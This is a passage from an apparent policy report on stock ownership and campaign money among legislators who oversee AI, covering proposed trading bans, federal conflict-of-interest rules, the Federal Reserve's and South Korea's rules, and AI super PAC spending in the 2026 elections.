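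A forced sale would remove her financial reason to favor Nvidia and prevent her from timing her trades around later briefings. During the 180 days before the deadline, however, she could still use a briefing to decide when to sell. Congress could require equal monthly sales instead. If she sold about $42,000 of Nvidia shares each month for six months, she would have little opportunity to act on any one secret.

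### How much AI is in an index fund?

Almost every proposal exempts broad investment funds, but an S&P 500 fund holds large companies in proportion to their market value, and several of the largest are AI companies. A household's indirect stake in a company is the value of the household's holding in the fund multiplied by the company's share of the fund.

Those shares change every day, so the table uses assumed figures that cover a plausible range. It shows what the household would lose if the companies' stock fell 14 percent, as Nvidia's did on November 20, 2026.

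| Assumption | Indirect holding in a $500,000 fund | Loss from a 14 percent fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia is 4 percent of the fund | $20,000 | $2,800 |
| Nvidia is 8 percent of the fund | $40,000 | $5,600 |
| All the large AI companies together are 30 percent | $150,000 | $21,000 |

Even at 8 percent, the household owns less than a sixth as much Nvidia stock through the fund as it does directly. The fund also holds stock in many of Nvidia's competitors and customers, so if a committee moved a chip order from Nvidia to AMD, the fund might lose on one company and gain on the other. The exemption therefore works well for decisions about which supplier to use.

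Moving money from individual stocks into an index fund works less well for a decision that affects the whole industry. Suppose the committee is considering pausing an AGI project, and members expect a pause to reduce the value of all large AI companies by 10 percent. The household could lose $15,000 through its index fund, or about 9 percent of a member's salary. A member with $5 million in the fund could lose $150,000. Selling her Nvidia shares and putting the money into the fund would reduce her stake in Nvidia, but she would still have good financial reasons to want AI companies to do well.

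Millions of voters share this interest in the stock market through their retirement accounts, which makes it easier to defend. If Congress banned index funds as well, members could own little except cash, government bonds and property, and they might care too little about the market that their constituents' pensions depend on. The exemption for index funds seems right for Congress as a whole, but it is harder to defend for a dozen legislators deciding in secret whether to stop a project, especially if some are very rich. Capping the value of the stock funds that cleared members can own would reduce the problem without banning funds for the rest of Congress.

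Funds that specialize in AI can give a member almost as much exposure to the industry as owning the companies directly. The Restore Trust in Congress Act and the HONEST Act would require members to sell these funds, because the bills exempt only funds that have no stated policy of concentrating on one industry. A fund of large, fast-growing companies could pass this test even if technology companies dominated it. Steil's July bill uses the looser definition in the disclosure law, which covers any fund that is either publicly traded or widely diversified, so a publicly traded AI fund would seem to qualify.

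The Restore Trust in Congress Act may also be too strict by accident. It exempts funds that trade on a stock exchange, but investors buy ordinary mutual funds from the fund company. Read literally, the bill would let a member keep an exchange-traded S&P 500 fund but make her sell a mutual fund that held the same shares. The HONEST Act avoids this by exempting both.

### Objections to a ban

Some people worry that a ban would discourage good candidates. An engineer might be willing to give up her salary to run for Congress but not to sell the company she founded. Congress could then lose some of the few people who understand AI well enough to oversee it. The bills' exemptions for small businesses would help some founders, but not those whose companies have grown large.

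A ban's effect on who runs for Congress is hard to measure because nobody keeps a record of people who decided not to run. Many current members already manage without trading. Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, told the House that 202 representatives and 56 senators had traded in the previous year, so about half of Congress had not. Morelle said that he and his wife sold all their stocks, including Microsoft and Google, when he arrived. These members may be unusually willing to give up their investments, but most potential candidates probably don't own enough stock for a ban to decide whether they run.

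Another objection is that forced sales are unfair to people who invested long before they entered politics. Steil gave the example of a new member who has saved for retirement or her children's college. A deadline might also make her sell at a bad time. If she had sold her Nvidia shares on November 20, 2026, she would have received 14 percent less than the day before.

Most of this harm is avoidable. She could put the money into a broad fund and keep saving for college, and both bills that require sales offer a way to postpone the tax. Under the Restore Trust in Congress Act, she would have months to choose when to sell. She would lose the chance to earn more than the market from one company, but that chance also gives her a reason to help the company.

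The House's ethics manual warns more broadly that forcing members to sell may "insulate legislators from the personal and economic interests" of the people they represent. This argument has some merit for a farmer or shopkeeper, though the exemptions for small businesses and family farms largely address it. It is weaker for Nvidia shares, because a member can learn what chip workers in her district need by talking to them, and most of her constituents don't own $250,000 of any company's stock.

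Rules for spouses are the hardest to justify, because a spouse hasn't run for office and may have a separate career. A fund manager might have to give up his job if his wife won an election. All three bills therefore let spouses trade for clients as part of their work and keep shares their employers pay them. The HONEST Act also lets them keep shares they receive for serving on a company's board.

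If a ban left spouses out, a member could move her brokerage account into her husband's name. Couples usually share their wealth, so she would benefit almost as much from his Nvidia shares as from her own. Several of the best-known cases in Congress, including Paul Pelosi's Nvidia purchases, involve a spouse's investments. The exemption for pay leaves another gap, because an AI company that couldn't sell shares to a senator could hire her husband and pay him in stock.

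## How do other institutions restrict officials' holdings in what they oversee?

Federal agencies, the US central bank and South Korea's legislature already restrict what their officials may own, so Congress could copy rules that others have tried. Some of these rules make officials sell shares, some stop them from buying more, and some let them keep their holdings but bar them from decisions that affect those holdings.

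### The criminal law for executive officials

The main US rule is 18 U.S.C. 208, a criminal statute that covers executive officials but not members of Congress. The statute, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), forbids an official from taking part "personally and substantially" in a contract, investigation or other particular matter in which he knows he has a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part. His financial interests include those of his spouse, minor children, business partners and any company with which he is negotiating for a job.

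A Pentagon official who owns $250,000 of Nvidia stock and recommends Nvidia's bid can break federal conflict-of-interest law even if Nvidia made the best offer and its shares then fell. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the stock affected the official's judgment or that the official made any money. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, or five years if the official acted willfully.

A "particular matter" can be broader than a contract. It includes rules and policies that focus on an identifiable class of people or companies, according to *Effects of Certain Ethics Requirements on DOD Hiring, Retention, and Operations* (Levine, Barna and colleagues, 2024), a study the Institute for Defense Analyses did for the Pentagon. A rule on exports of AI chips would probably qualify because only a few companies make them.

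Small holdings are exempt. The limits in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* depend on the kind of decision and apply to the household's combined holdings:

| What the household owns | Limit | Example of what the official may do |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in companies that are parties to a contract or similar matter | $15,000 in total | Judge Nvidia's bid while owning $10,000 of Nvidia |
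| Shares in other companies that the same matter affects | $25,000 in total, including any shares in the parties | Judge Nvidia's bid while owning $20,000 of AMD |
| Shares in companies affected by a general rule | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all of them | Help write a chip export rule while owning $20,000 each of Nvidia and AMD |
| Funds that concentrate on the affected industry | $50,000 in total | Work on the same rule while owning $40,000 of a semiconductor fund |
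| Diversified funds | None | Work on any of these while owning $500,000 of an S&P 500 fund |

The exemptions for shares apply only to public companies, so an official with $1,000 of a private AI startup can't rely on them. Officials with public shares also have to watch the price. In one of the regulation's examples, an employee is monitoring a contractor's work when his stock in the company rises from below the $15,000 limit to $17,500. Once he learns this, he must stop the work, get a waiver, or sell the excess. This could happen often with an AI stock, since a $14,000 holding would pass the limit after a rise of about 7 percent.

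The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the limit for contracts from $5,000 to $15,000. The higher limit saves officials from standing aside over trivial sums, and it still seems low enough that few senior officials would risk their careers for that amount.

### Waivers

An official with a larger holding can ask for a waiver by describing the decision and the interest to the person responsible for appointing them. That person may let the official take part after finding in writing that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the official's integrity. Members of federal advisory committees face a looser test and can get a waiver if the government's need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

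The people who grant conflict-of-interest waivers often want the official to do the work. In 2025 the White House gave waivers to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The waivers let him work on AI policy while he kept some AI investments, though he had sold others. A president may reasonably want an adviser who knows the industry, but the White House was judging the conflict of someone it had chosen for the job.

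Ethics officials can also approve arrangements that look bad later. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Public Integrity and Anti-Corruption Laws* (2023), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a Pentagon official who, with ethics officials' approval, had owned shares in the Chinese technology company Alibaba while advising on an investment ban.

Agencies must release waivers on request, which gives outsiders a way to object. But agencies may withhold anything that freedom-of-information law exempts, including classified information. An agency might therefore redact the company and the decision from a waiver for work on a secret AI project, or withhold the waiver entirely.

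### Postponing the tax on a required sale

An official who has to sell shares may owe a lot of tax at once. The U.S. Code's *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements* lets the official postpone the tax by getting a certificate of divestiture, selling the shares, and, within 60 days, putting the money into permitted investments, which are mainly government securities and diversified funds.

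Suppose he bought Nvidia shares for $50,000 and they are now worth $250,000. He has a gain of $200,000, and at a capital gains rate of 15 percent he would owe:

0.15 × ($250,000 − $50,000) = $30,000

If he gets a certificate and puts the full $250,000 into a broad fund, he owes no tax yet. If he reinvests only $200,000, he pays $7,500 in tax now on the $50,000 he kept. The DoD Standards of Conduct Office's *Overview of Stock Divestiture Requirements Under 10 U.S.C. § 988* (2023) notes that a certificate only postpones the tax, so it doesn't help someone who has no gain, such as an official who has just inherited the shares.

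Executive officials, federal judges, and their spouses and dependent children can use these certificates, but members of Congress can't. If Congress made its members sell without changing the tax law, they would get worse tax treatment than a Pentagon official selling the same stock, and could fairly complain. The two main bills that would force members to sell address this problem.

### What the Senate Armed Services Committee asks of others

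The Senate Armed Services Committee has long required Pentagon nominees to sell their shares in defense contractors before confirmation, but its own members have not had to follow the same rule.

Federal News Network's *DoD conflict of interest rule does not apply to senators* summarizes a 2010 Washington Post report on a double standard in the Senate Armed Services Committee. The committee barred presidential appointees and its entire staff from owning stocks or bonds in the more than 48,000 companies with Pentagon contracts. Senators on the committee could own them, although they received classified briefings on weapons and contracts. Between 2004 and 2009, 19 of the 28 senators did, and their holdings were worth between $3.8 million and $10.2 million. Defenders of the rule said that voters could remove a senator who seemed to be profiting improperly.

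The committee made the rule for nominees itself, without a statute, and could change it just as easily. For 25 years it also required officials with pensions from defense contractors to buy insurance that guaranteed the value of their benefits, so that they would have no reason to protect a former employer's finances. Government Executive's *Senate committee lifts ethics rule for Defense nominees* (2005) reports that the committee's leaders dropped this requirement in a letter to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld.

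The rule on shares still exists in a much weaker form. Until 2021, civilian nominees had to give up holdings in any company with at least $25,000 of Pentagon contracts in the previous year. Levine and colleagues put the number of such companies at more than 30,000, a number that could change every year. Even a $500 holding counted, though broad funds were generally exempt. In February 2021 the committee cut the list to match 10 U.S.C. 988, a law Congress had passed in 2019.

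A federal law bars Senate-confirmed Pentagon officials, as well as senior officers and civilians in key purchasing jobs, from owning more than $15,000 of stock in any company that was among the department's ten largest contractors in any of the last five fiscal years. The limit includes stock owned by their spouses and minor children.

A list of ten companies is far too short for AI. The Standards of Conduct Office says the list usually contains some combination of the same 11 companies, which makes compliance easy but means that an official could own any amount of stock in a newer supplier. The list is also slow to change because the office builds it from figures that the government publishes each summer for the previous fiscal year. If a chipmaker won an enormous contract in October 2026, at the start of fiscal year 2027, it might not appear on the list until the summer of 2028. The law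 covers only publicly traded stock, so it would not apply to a stake in OpenAI.

In July 2022 the House voted to extend the ban to companies with at least $1 billion a year in Pentagon contracts, a group Roll Call estimated at about 75. That change didn't become law, and a September 2026 update of the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on Ownership or Trading of Stocks in Certain Companies* still covers only the top ten.

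Senators on the committee can still invest in all of these companies. It is less clear whether the committee still applies its old ban to all its staff, though the general Senate rule on staff holdings covers some of them.

The best argument for extending the ban to senators is the reason for imposing it on nominees. Levine and colleagues explain that the Pentagon's most senior officials are a small group who regularly discuss major issues with one another, even when no decision is pending. Making them sell their holdings lets them join these conversations without checking their portfolios first. A cleared committee would be even smaller, and its members would have at least as much trouble telling which discussions affected their shares.

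### Lists of forbidden companies

Agencies can also list investments their employees may not hold. Levine and colleagues describe two tests in the federal ethics rules. An agency may ban a type of investment for a group of employees if owning it would make a reasonable person question whether the agency was impartial. It may also order one employee to sell an investment if recusing herself would keep her from work central to her job, or if nobody else could readily do the work. The second test would fit an overseer whose project depended on a single AI lab.

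The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, publishes a yearly list of companies whose securities its commissioners, many of its employees, and their spouses and minor children may not own. The list includes publicly traded owners of nuclear plants, makers of reactors, and important companies that process nuclear fuel. It can also include energy funds that invest more than a quarter of their assets in such companies.

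The Food and Drug Administration generally bars its employees from having financial interests in the businesses it regulates, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, bars certain employees from owning bank stock. The usual exemption for holdings of up to $15,000 doesn't cover holdings that break these rules. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited financial interests*, a bank regulator's employee who improperly buys $2,000 of bank stock can't use the exemption.

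A published list is easy to follow and check. An employee doesn't have to work out whether a meeting might affect her shares, and an ethics officer needs only her holdings and the list. This works well for nuclear power because plants need public licenses and take years to build. AI suppliers can become important much faster, so an AI list would need updating more than once a year. If a project's suppliers were secret, the list would also have to cover the whole sector.

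### The Federal Reserve after its trading scandal

The Federal Reserve sets interest rates, and its decisions can move the price of almost every stock. In September 2021, after news reports about their investments, two of its regional presidents, Robert Kaplan of Dallas and Eric Rosengren of Boston, announced that they would leave. The reports concerned investments in 2020, when the Fed was supporting markets during the pandemic. Kaplan had made many stock trades of more than $1 million each. The Fed's inspector general later found that both men's trading created the appearance of a conflict of interest, but did not find that it broke the law or the Fed's trading rules.

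Section 208 already covered officials of the Fed's regional banks, but a change in interest rates affects nearly everybody, so it probably doesn't count as a "particular matter" under that law. The Fed therefore needed a rule that restricted trading directly, and in 2022 it barred its top officials from buying individual stocks or funds that concentrate on one industry. They must get approval for any other trades, give 45 days' notice that they can't retract, and hold investments for at least a year. They also may not trade around policy meetings or when markets are under heavy stress.

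The Fed's rules would fix a weakness in the House bill that would ban only purchases. Under that bill, a member could file a notice every week and sell almost whenever she liked. The Fed's rules would make her commit to a sale more than 45 days ahead, before she had heard the next few briefings. But information about an AI contract could easily stay secret for longer than that, so an official who had just heard it could still file a notice, wait, and sell before it became public.

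Fed officials have broken the rules. Raphael Bostic, the president of the Atlanta Fed, disclosed in 2022 that managers had traded in his accounts when trading was forbidden. The inspector general found that he had violated several policies but saw no evidence that he had used confidential information. In 2025 a financial report showed that the household of Adriana Kugler, who had recently left the Fed's board, had traded individual stocks despite the ban.

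Officials had to report the trades, and the Fed could establish a violation from the dates and the names of the stocks without proving what anyone knew, so these cases don't show that the rules failed. They do suggest that an official needs to control the people who invest for her, since a ban is of little use if her broker or husband doesn't know what it prohibits.

### South Korea's rule for legislators

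South Korea is the most useful model for Congress because its rule already applies to legislators. If members of the National Assembly or other senior officials and their close family own more than 30 million won of stock (roughly $20,000), the Public Service Ethics Act requires them to sell the shares or put them in a blind trust, unless a review committee decides that the shares are unrelated to the official's work.

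The review committee has nine members and sits in the government's personnel ministry. The president appoints all nine, including three chosen by the legislature and three nominated by the chief justice. The review committee considers whether the official could get inside information about the company or influence its share price, and a legislator's committee seat is an important factor. Someone on the science committee might have to give up AI shares that a colleague on the agriculture committee could keep.

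The trustee generally has 60 days to sell the shares placed in the trust, but can ask for more time, and there may be no buyers for shares in a private company. After the sale, the trustee may invest the money without telling the owner how. An American blind trust, by contrast, can keep a member's original shares for years.

The Constitutional Court upheld the requirement in 2012, but the rule can drive willing officials out of office. In 2024 the mayor of Guro, a district of Seoul, resigned after losing a legal fight over shares worth about 17 billion won (about $12 million) in an engineering company he had founded. Voters had elected him knowing he was a businessman. An AI founder elected to Congress could likewise have to choose between her shares and her seat, although a narrower rule would only keep her off certain committees.

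### The case of Lee Choon-suak

On August 4, 2025, a news photographer caught a senior Korean legislator, Lee Choon-suak, looking at a stock-trading account on his phone during a session of the National Assembly. The account was in his aide's name and held shares in the internet company Naver and the technology company LG CNS. The same day, the government announced the five teams it had chosen to build national AI models, two of which were led by businesses belonging to Naver and the LG group.

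Lee had just helped plan the new government's economic policy as head of a division of the National Planning and Advisory Committee. His work there included AI, so the obvious suspicion was that he had bought the shares because he knew which companies would benefit. He gave up the chair of the legislature's judiciary committee and left the ruling Democratic Party.

Investigators did not find enough evidence to charge him with using undisclosed information. Financial News' *Prosecutors indict independent lawmaker Lee Chun-seok without detention* (2026), which spells his name differently, reports that the police decided against referring him on that allegation. Prosecutors asked the police to investigate again, reviewed the records and accepted the decision.

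Prosecutors indicted Lee on September 8, 2026, for hiding the trades. They say his aide gave him a phone with a trading app around March 2020, and again around June 2024, soon after he began a new term. The account held more than 30 million won of stock, and he neither sold it nor put it in a blind trust by the legal deadline. They also charged him with taking about 29 million won in improper gifts for a family funeral and a wedding. The aide allegedly had a secretary shred documents and remove a laptop from Lee's office after the story broke, and both the aide and the secretary also face charges.

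At the first hearing, on November 11, Lee admitted trading in the aide's name but denied doing so to evade the law or commit a crime, according to 유 (2026), *'주식 차명거래' 이춘석 의원, 첫 재판서 "범죄 목적 없어…법리 다툴 것"*, a report for the Korean news agency Newspim. The trial is still at an early stage.

The case shows a weakness of the Korean system, because the review committee could not judge shares that it didn't know about. A photograph revealed them after years of financial reports had not. An American member could hide shares in much the same way, and no list of forbidden companies would reveal them. The case also shows a strength. Once the account came to light, prosecutors could charge Lee with owning too much stock and concealing it, and those charges didn't depend on what he had learned about AI policy. American investigators had no such charge available in Richard Burr's case, because he was free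 to own his shares.

### The atomic-energy precedents

The closest American precedent for a cleared AI committee is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear program from 1946 to 1977. It had nine members from each chamber, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the program, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Private companies did much of the secret work. General Electric, whose stock anyone could buy, ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington state.

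The 1946 law that created the committee set no limit on what its members could own. It is unclear whether the committee had an informal rule. House members did not have to disclose their finances until 1968. A member could have owned General Electric stock throughout the early Cold War without his voters knowing about the shares or much of the company's work.

The law was somewhat stricter with the commissioners who ran the agency. It barred them from having any other business or job, which would have stopped a commissioner from working for a contractor but not from owning its shares. Section 208, which took effect in early 1963 and replaced a similar older law, applied to the commissioners as it did to other executive officials. The joint committee is therefore a useful example of how a few legislators can oversee a secret technical program, but its founding law contains no model for restricting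 their investments.

### Rules a legislature could apply to itself

The hypothetical household from the discussion of the trading bans owned $250,000 of Nvidia, $100,000 of a private AI startup and $500,000 of an S&P 500 fund. If the member worked in AI oversight and the other institutions' rules applied to her, she would face these limits:

| Rule | Nvidia shares | Private AI startup | S&P 500 fund |
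|---|---|---|---|
| Section 208 | Keep, but stay out of matters affecting Nvidia unless she gets a waiver | Keep, but stay out of matters affecting the startup unless she gets a waiver | Keep |
| Section 988 | Keep, unless Nvidia becomes a top-ten contractor | Keep | Keep |
| Armed Services Committee policy for civilian nominees before 2021 | Sell if Nvidia had $25,000 of Pentagon contracts | Sell if the startup had $25,000 of Pentagon contracts | Keep |
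| South Korean law | Sell or put in a blind trust if job-related | Sell or put in a blind trust if job-related | Keep |

Section 208 would be the hardest of these to extend to legislators. The crime is taking part in a decision, and a member of Congress takes part by voting, debating and working in committee. Prosecutors generally can't use those acts as evidence under the Speech or Debate Clause, so they would struggle to prove that the member took part. A ban on ownership avoids this problem because a brokerage statement is enough to prove a violation.

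The Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules, so either could adopt an ownership ban for certain committees without approval from the other chamber or the president. The House adopts its rules by majority vote at the start of each Congress, and the new Democratic majority could include a ban in January 2027. The rule could exempt small holdings, as the $15,000 limit does, ban holdings in a published list of AI companies, and require 45 days' notice, as the Fed does, for any sale after the first deadline. Penalties could include fines and the loss of a committee seat. But only a statute could create new crimes or let members postpone the tax on their sales.

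A chamber could also have outsiders decide which shares are related to a member's work, as Korea does. Members might resist giving that power to a ministry, as in Korea, because a president could use it against critics. A panel of retired judges appointed by both parties' leaders would reduce that risk, though the judges would need security clearance if they had to consider secret contracts.

The Senate Armed Services Committee could start with the rule it already applies to Pentagon nominees, though the current version is too narrow to cover most AI companies. The older version covered every significant contractor, which meant thousands of companies. Tracking that many would be a heavy burden for senators, as it was for nominees, but a list of AI suppliers would be much shorter.

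In June 2026 the committee split along party lines over a Democratic proposal to stop the Pentagon from investing in companies tied to President Trump, his Cabinet or their families. NOTUS's *Republicans Block Pentagon Investment Ban Aimed at Trump Family* reports that the proposal failed 14 to 13 after Republicans called it a partisan attack. A rule that covered the committee's own members from both parties would be harder to dismiss as partisan, but the senators voting on it would include those who would have to sell their holdings.

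## What does campaign money from defense and AI companies buy?

A legislator who sold all her AI shares could still raise campaign money from the companies she oversees. There is good evidence that donors get more access to members of Congress, and that companies direct their money to the legislators who handle issues that affect them. The evidence that donations change votes is much weaker. But the largest AI donors now mostly pay for advertising by outside groups. That spending may affect oversight by frightening legislators whom the ads never target.

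### The legal routes

Federal law bars companies from giving their own money to candidates for Congress. A company can instead set up a political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary donations, mainly from executives and shareholders, and passes them on. In the 2025–2026 elections, an established company PAC could give a candidate $5,000 for the primary and another $5,000 for the general election. Many members also run a leadership PAC, a second committee that supports their allies, to which the company PAC could give $5,000 a year. One company could therefore direct $20,000 to one member over two years.

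Executives can give their own money, up to $3,500 per candidate per election, so ten executives could give a member $70,000 across a primary and a general election. They can also ask other people to give. According to the Brennan Center, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly hosted an AI-focused fundraiser in March 2025 for Mark Warner of Virginia. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and so belongs to the Gang of Eight. He has introduced legislation to regulate AI and has promoted investment in it.

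A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give to candidates or plan its advertising with them. It must name its donors, but if a donor is a nonprofit, the public often can't learn where the money came from, because most nonprofits don't have to name their own donors.

| Route | Limit in 2025–2026 | Does the public learn who gave? | May a federal contractor use it? |
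|---|---|---|---|
| Company PAC | $5,000 per candidate per election | Yes | Yes |
| Executive's personal gift | $3,500 per candidate per election | Yes, above $200 | Yes, if the executive uses his own money |
| Super PAC | None | Yes, unless the donor is a nonprofit | The company may not give, but its executives may |
| Nonprofit | None | Usually not | Not for a political purpose |

### AI money in the 2026 elections

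AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Most of the money came from two rival networks.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million together. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. Critics of Anthropic suspect that the rules it favors would also help its business.

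Meta has its own committees, which concentrate on state elections. An online tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, found that these committees had spent $1.9 million in total and that the two largest, which held $45 million and $20 million, had been inactive up to June 22.

| Group | Raised | Spent for or against candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's super PACs | $80.8 million | $37.3 million |
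| Public First's two main spending committees | About $29 million by September 30 | $26.4 million by December 1 |
| Meta's committees | At least $65 million | $1.9 million by June 22 |

The figures for Leading the Future come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The figures for Public First are totals from two pages of another tracker, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* and *Defending Our Values PAC*. The trackers don't always agree. Gage, using Transformer's data, put spending by the industry's side at only $27.9 million on November 6, and spending by all the groups that favor more regulation at $44.4 million. On either count, the groups that favor regulation spent more.

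The groups have announced larger totals than their filings show. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be money in its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. Some pledges also fell through, including a further $25 million that Brockman withdrew after OpenAI employees objected, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

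Public First relies more on undisclosed donors than its rival does. About 80 percent of the money its two spending committees had raised by September 30 came directly from its nonprofit. Anthropic and some of its employees have disclosed their gifts to the nonprofit, but the public can't see who gave the rest. Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections. Anthropic's money can still increase election spending, because the nonprofit can use it for other work and spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

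### What the candidates' backers got

The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who held similar views. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

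In November its candidates lost the Senate race in South Carolina and close House races in Montana and North Carolina, but Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat it backed, won. The Democrats backed by Public First won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Altman had concluded by October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

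These results are weak evidence of how well the money worked, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and would probably have won many of these races anyway. In a poll before the election, less than 0.5 percent of voters called AI or data centers their most important issue (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*).

The money that went to candidates who were certain to win may matter more for oversight. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) counted 105 contests in which AI or cryptocurrency groups spent money even though the outcome was never in doubt. She argues that the groups were buying or rewarding loyalty and improving their win rates. A member with a safe seat has a good chance of staying in Congress long enough to lead a committee, so a group that wants allies among future overseers has good reason to help him even if he doesn't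 need it.

One of Public First's committees spent about $808,000 supporting Kevin Hern, the new Oklahoma senator whose household reported AI investments. A rule requiring him to sell those investments would not address the campaign spending.

### Gifts from defense contractors

Defense companies mostly use the older method of giving directly to candidates. The watchdog group Public Citizen calculated in July 2022 that the industry had given more than $10 million in that election cycle to members of the two Armed Services committees, or roughly $120,000 per member. That total is only a little more than Leading the Future spent against Bores alone, although the two sums aren't fully comparable, because a member controls how her campaign uses a direct gift but not how a super PAC advertises.

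Public Citizen found that members who voted to add tens of billions of dollars to the defense budget had received, on average, more than three times as much from the defense industry as members who voted against. This doesn't show that the contributions changed any votes. Contractors prefer to support members who already want a larger military, and many of those members represent districts with bases or weapons factories.

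### What donors get

Researchers can test the effect of donations on access more easily than the effect on votes, because they can vary what an office knows about the people asking for a meeting. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that was trying to arrange meetings between its members and 191 congressional offices. Everyone due to attend had given to campaigns. The group randomly chose whether to describe them to each office as "local constituents" or "local campaign donors".

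Only 2.4 percent of the offices that heard "constituents" offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 12.5 percent of those that heard "donors". Because the descriptions were assigned at random, the difference can't be due to donors having more important business or friendlier representatives. Few offices offered such meetings, so the exact ratio is uncertain, and the experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed policy. But a program contractor's executive would have reason to value even a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of meeting an overseer.

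*How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?* (Fouirnaies and Hall, 2018) found that interest groups gave more to legislators who joined the committees that dealt with the groups' business. The groups also moved considerable sums to legislators who gained procedural power, such as control over which bills reach a vote. The study used more than 440,000 records of committee seats and donations to legislators in 99 state chambers between 1988 and 2014. It compared donations to the same legislator before and after a change of position, which removes the effect of lasting traits such as charm or a wealthy district.

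Powell and Grimmer (2016), in *Money in Exile*, found that when members of Congress were forced off a committee, the industries it oversaw cut their donations to those members and gave more to new committee members from the other party. Members can be forced off when their party loses many seats in an election, because the party then gets fewer places on each committee and its most junior members often have to leave. If a legislator changes committees by choice, her interests may have changed, and donors might be responding to that. But the members who were forced off had the same beliefs as before, so the industries seem to have been paying for access to the committee.

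The same thing will happen to Republicans in January 2027, when the Democrats take over and reassign seats. If the pattern holds, defense and AI companies will soon shift money from the Republicans who lose their Armed Services seats to the Democrats who join the committee.

### Do donations change votes?

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed nearly 40 studies of PAC donations and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, donations either had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for what the donor wanted. The paper concluded that a member's beliefs, party and voters explain most votes.

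They also asked why companies give so little if donations buy policy. Defense companies and people associated with them gave about $13 million in the 2000 elections, while the government spent $134 billion on defense procurement. If a few thousand dollars could reliably influence a contract, competing companies should have bid the price of influence much higher. The researchers suggest that most campaign money is more like spending on a hobby than an investment, because it comes from individuals who enjoy taking part in politics.

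Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020), in *Quid Pro Quo?*, tested whether companies profit when the candidates they support win. They compared companies whose candidates narrowly won with those whose candidates narrowly lost, since chance largely decides very close elections. The companies that supported winners did not gain significantly more than those that supported losers.

These findings are reassuring about ordinary votes, but they leave room for effects that would matter to a contractor. Suppose an AI company's PAC gave $10,000 to each of 15 overseers, and the company hoped for a $10 billion contract with a 10 percent profit margin. The donations would pay for themselves if they raised its chance of winning by:

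(15 × $10,000) ÷ $1,000,000,000 = 0.00015, or 0.015 percentage points

A sentence in a committee report, or a phone call to a program manager, could help a donor that is a contractor more than a vote on a bill that was going to pass anyway. No study of votes or share prices could detect changes this small. *Campaign Contributions, Access, and Government Contracting* (Witko 2011) found that companies that gave more to federal candidates later won more contracts, after accounting for the contracts they already had. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because a company that is about to expand its government business may start donating and bidding at the same time.

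Most of the studies that found weak effects looked at public votes, where voters and journalists could punish a member who seemed to have sold her vote. A member of a committee that handles classified programs would have less to fear, because the public sees less of its work.

### Spending as a threat

Legislators can also fear that campaign money will be spent against them. Sledge says AI super PACs follow a model from the cryptocurrency industry, which built a very large fund to punish candidates who opposed its preferred rules and support those who might help it.

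The best-known target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was skeptical of cryptocurrency. Crypto super PACs spent about $40 million on his 2024 race, and he lost. Their flagship group, Fairshake, took credit. Congress then passed a major bill that the industry wanted, according to a CNBC article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Brown might well have lost without the advertising, since President Trump won Ohio by about 11 points that year, but his defeat could still make other legislators worry about being targeted next.

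Threats could help explain why there is so little money in politics. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models an interest group that can promise to help a candidate or threaten to help her opponent. If she believes the threat, she gives way, and the group never has to spend the money. A researcher who compared donations with votes would find almost no donations and conclude that the group had little influence.

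Leading the Future ended the 2026 elections with just over $20 million left, according to Stan. That would pay for about two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores. Each member of a committee may fear being one of the two targets, even though the group can't afford to target them all.

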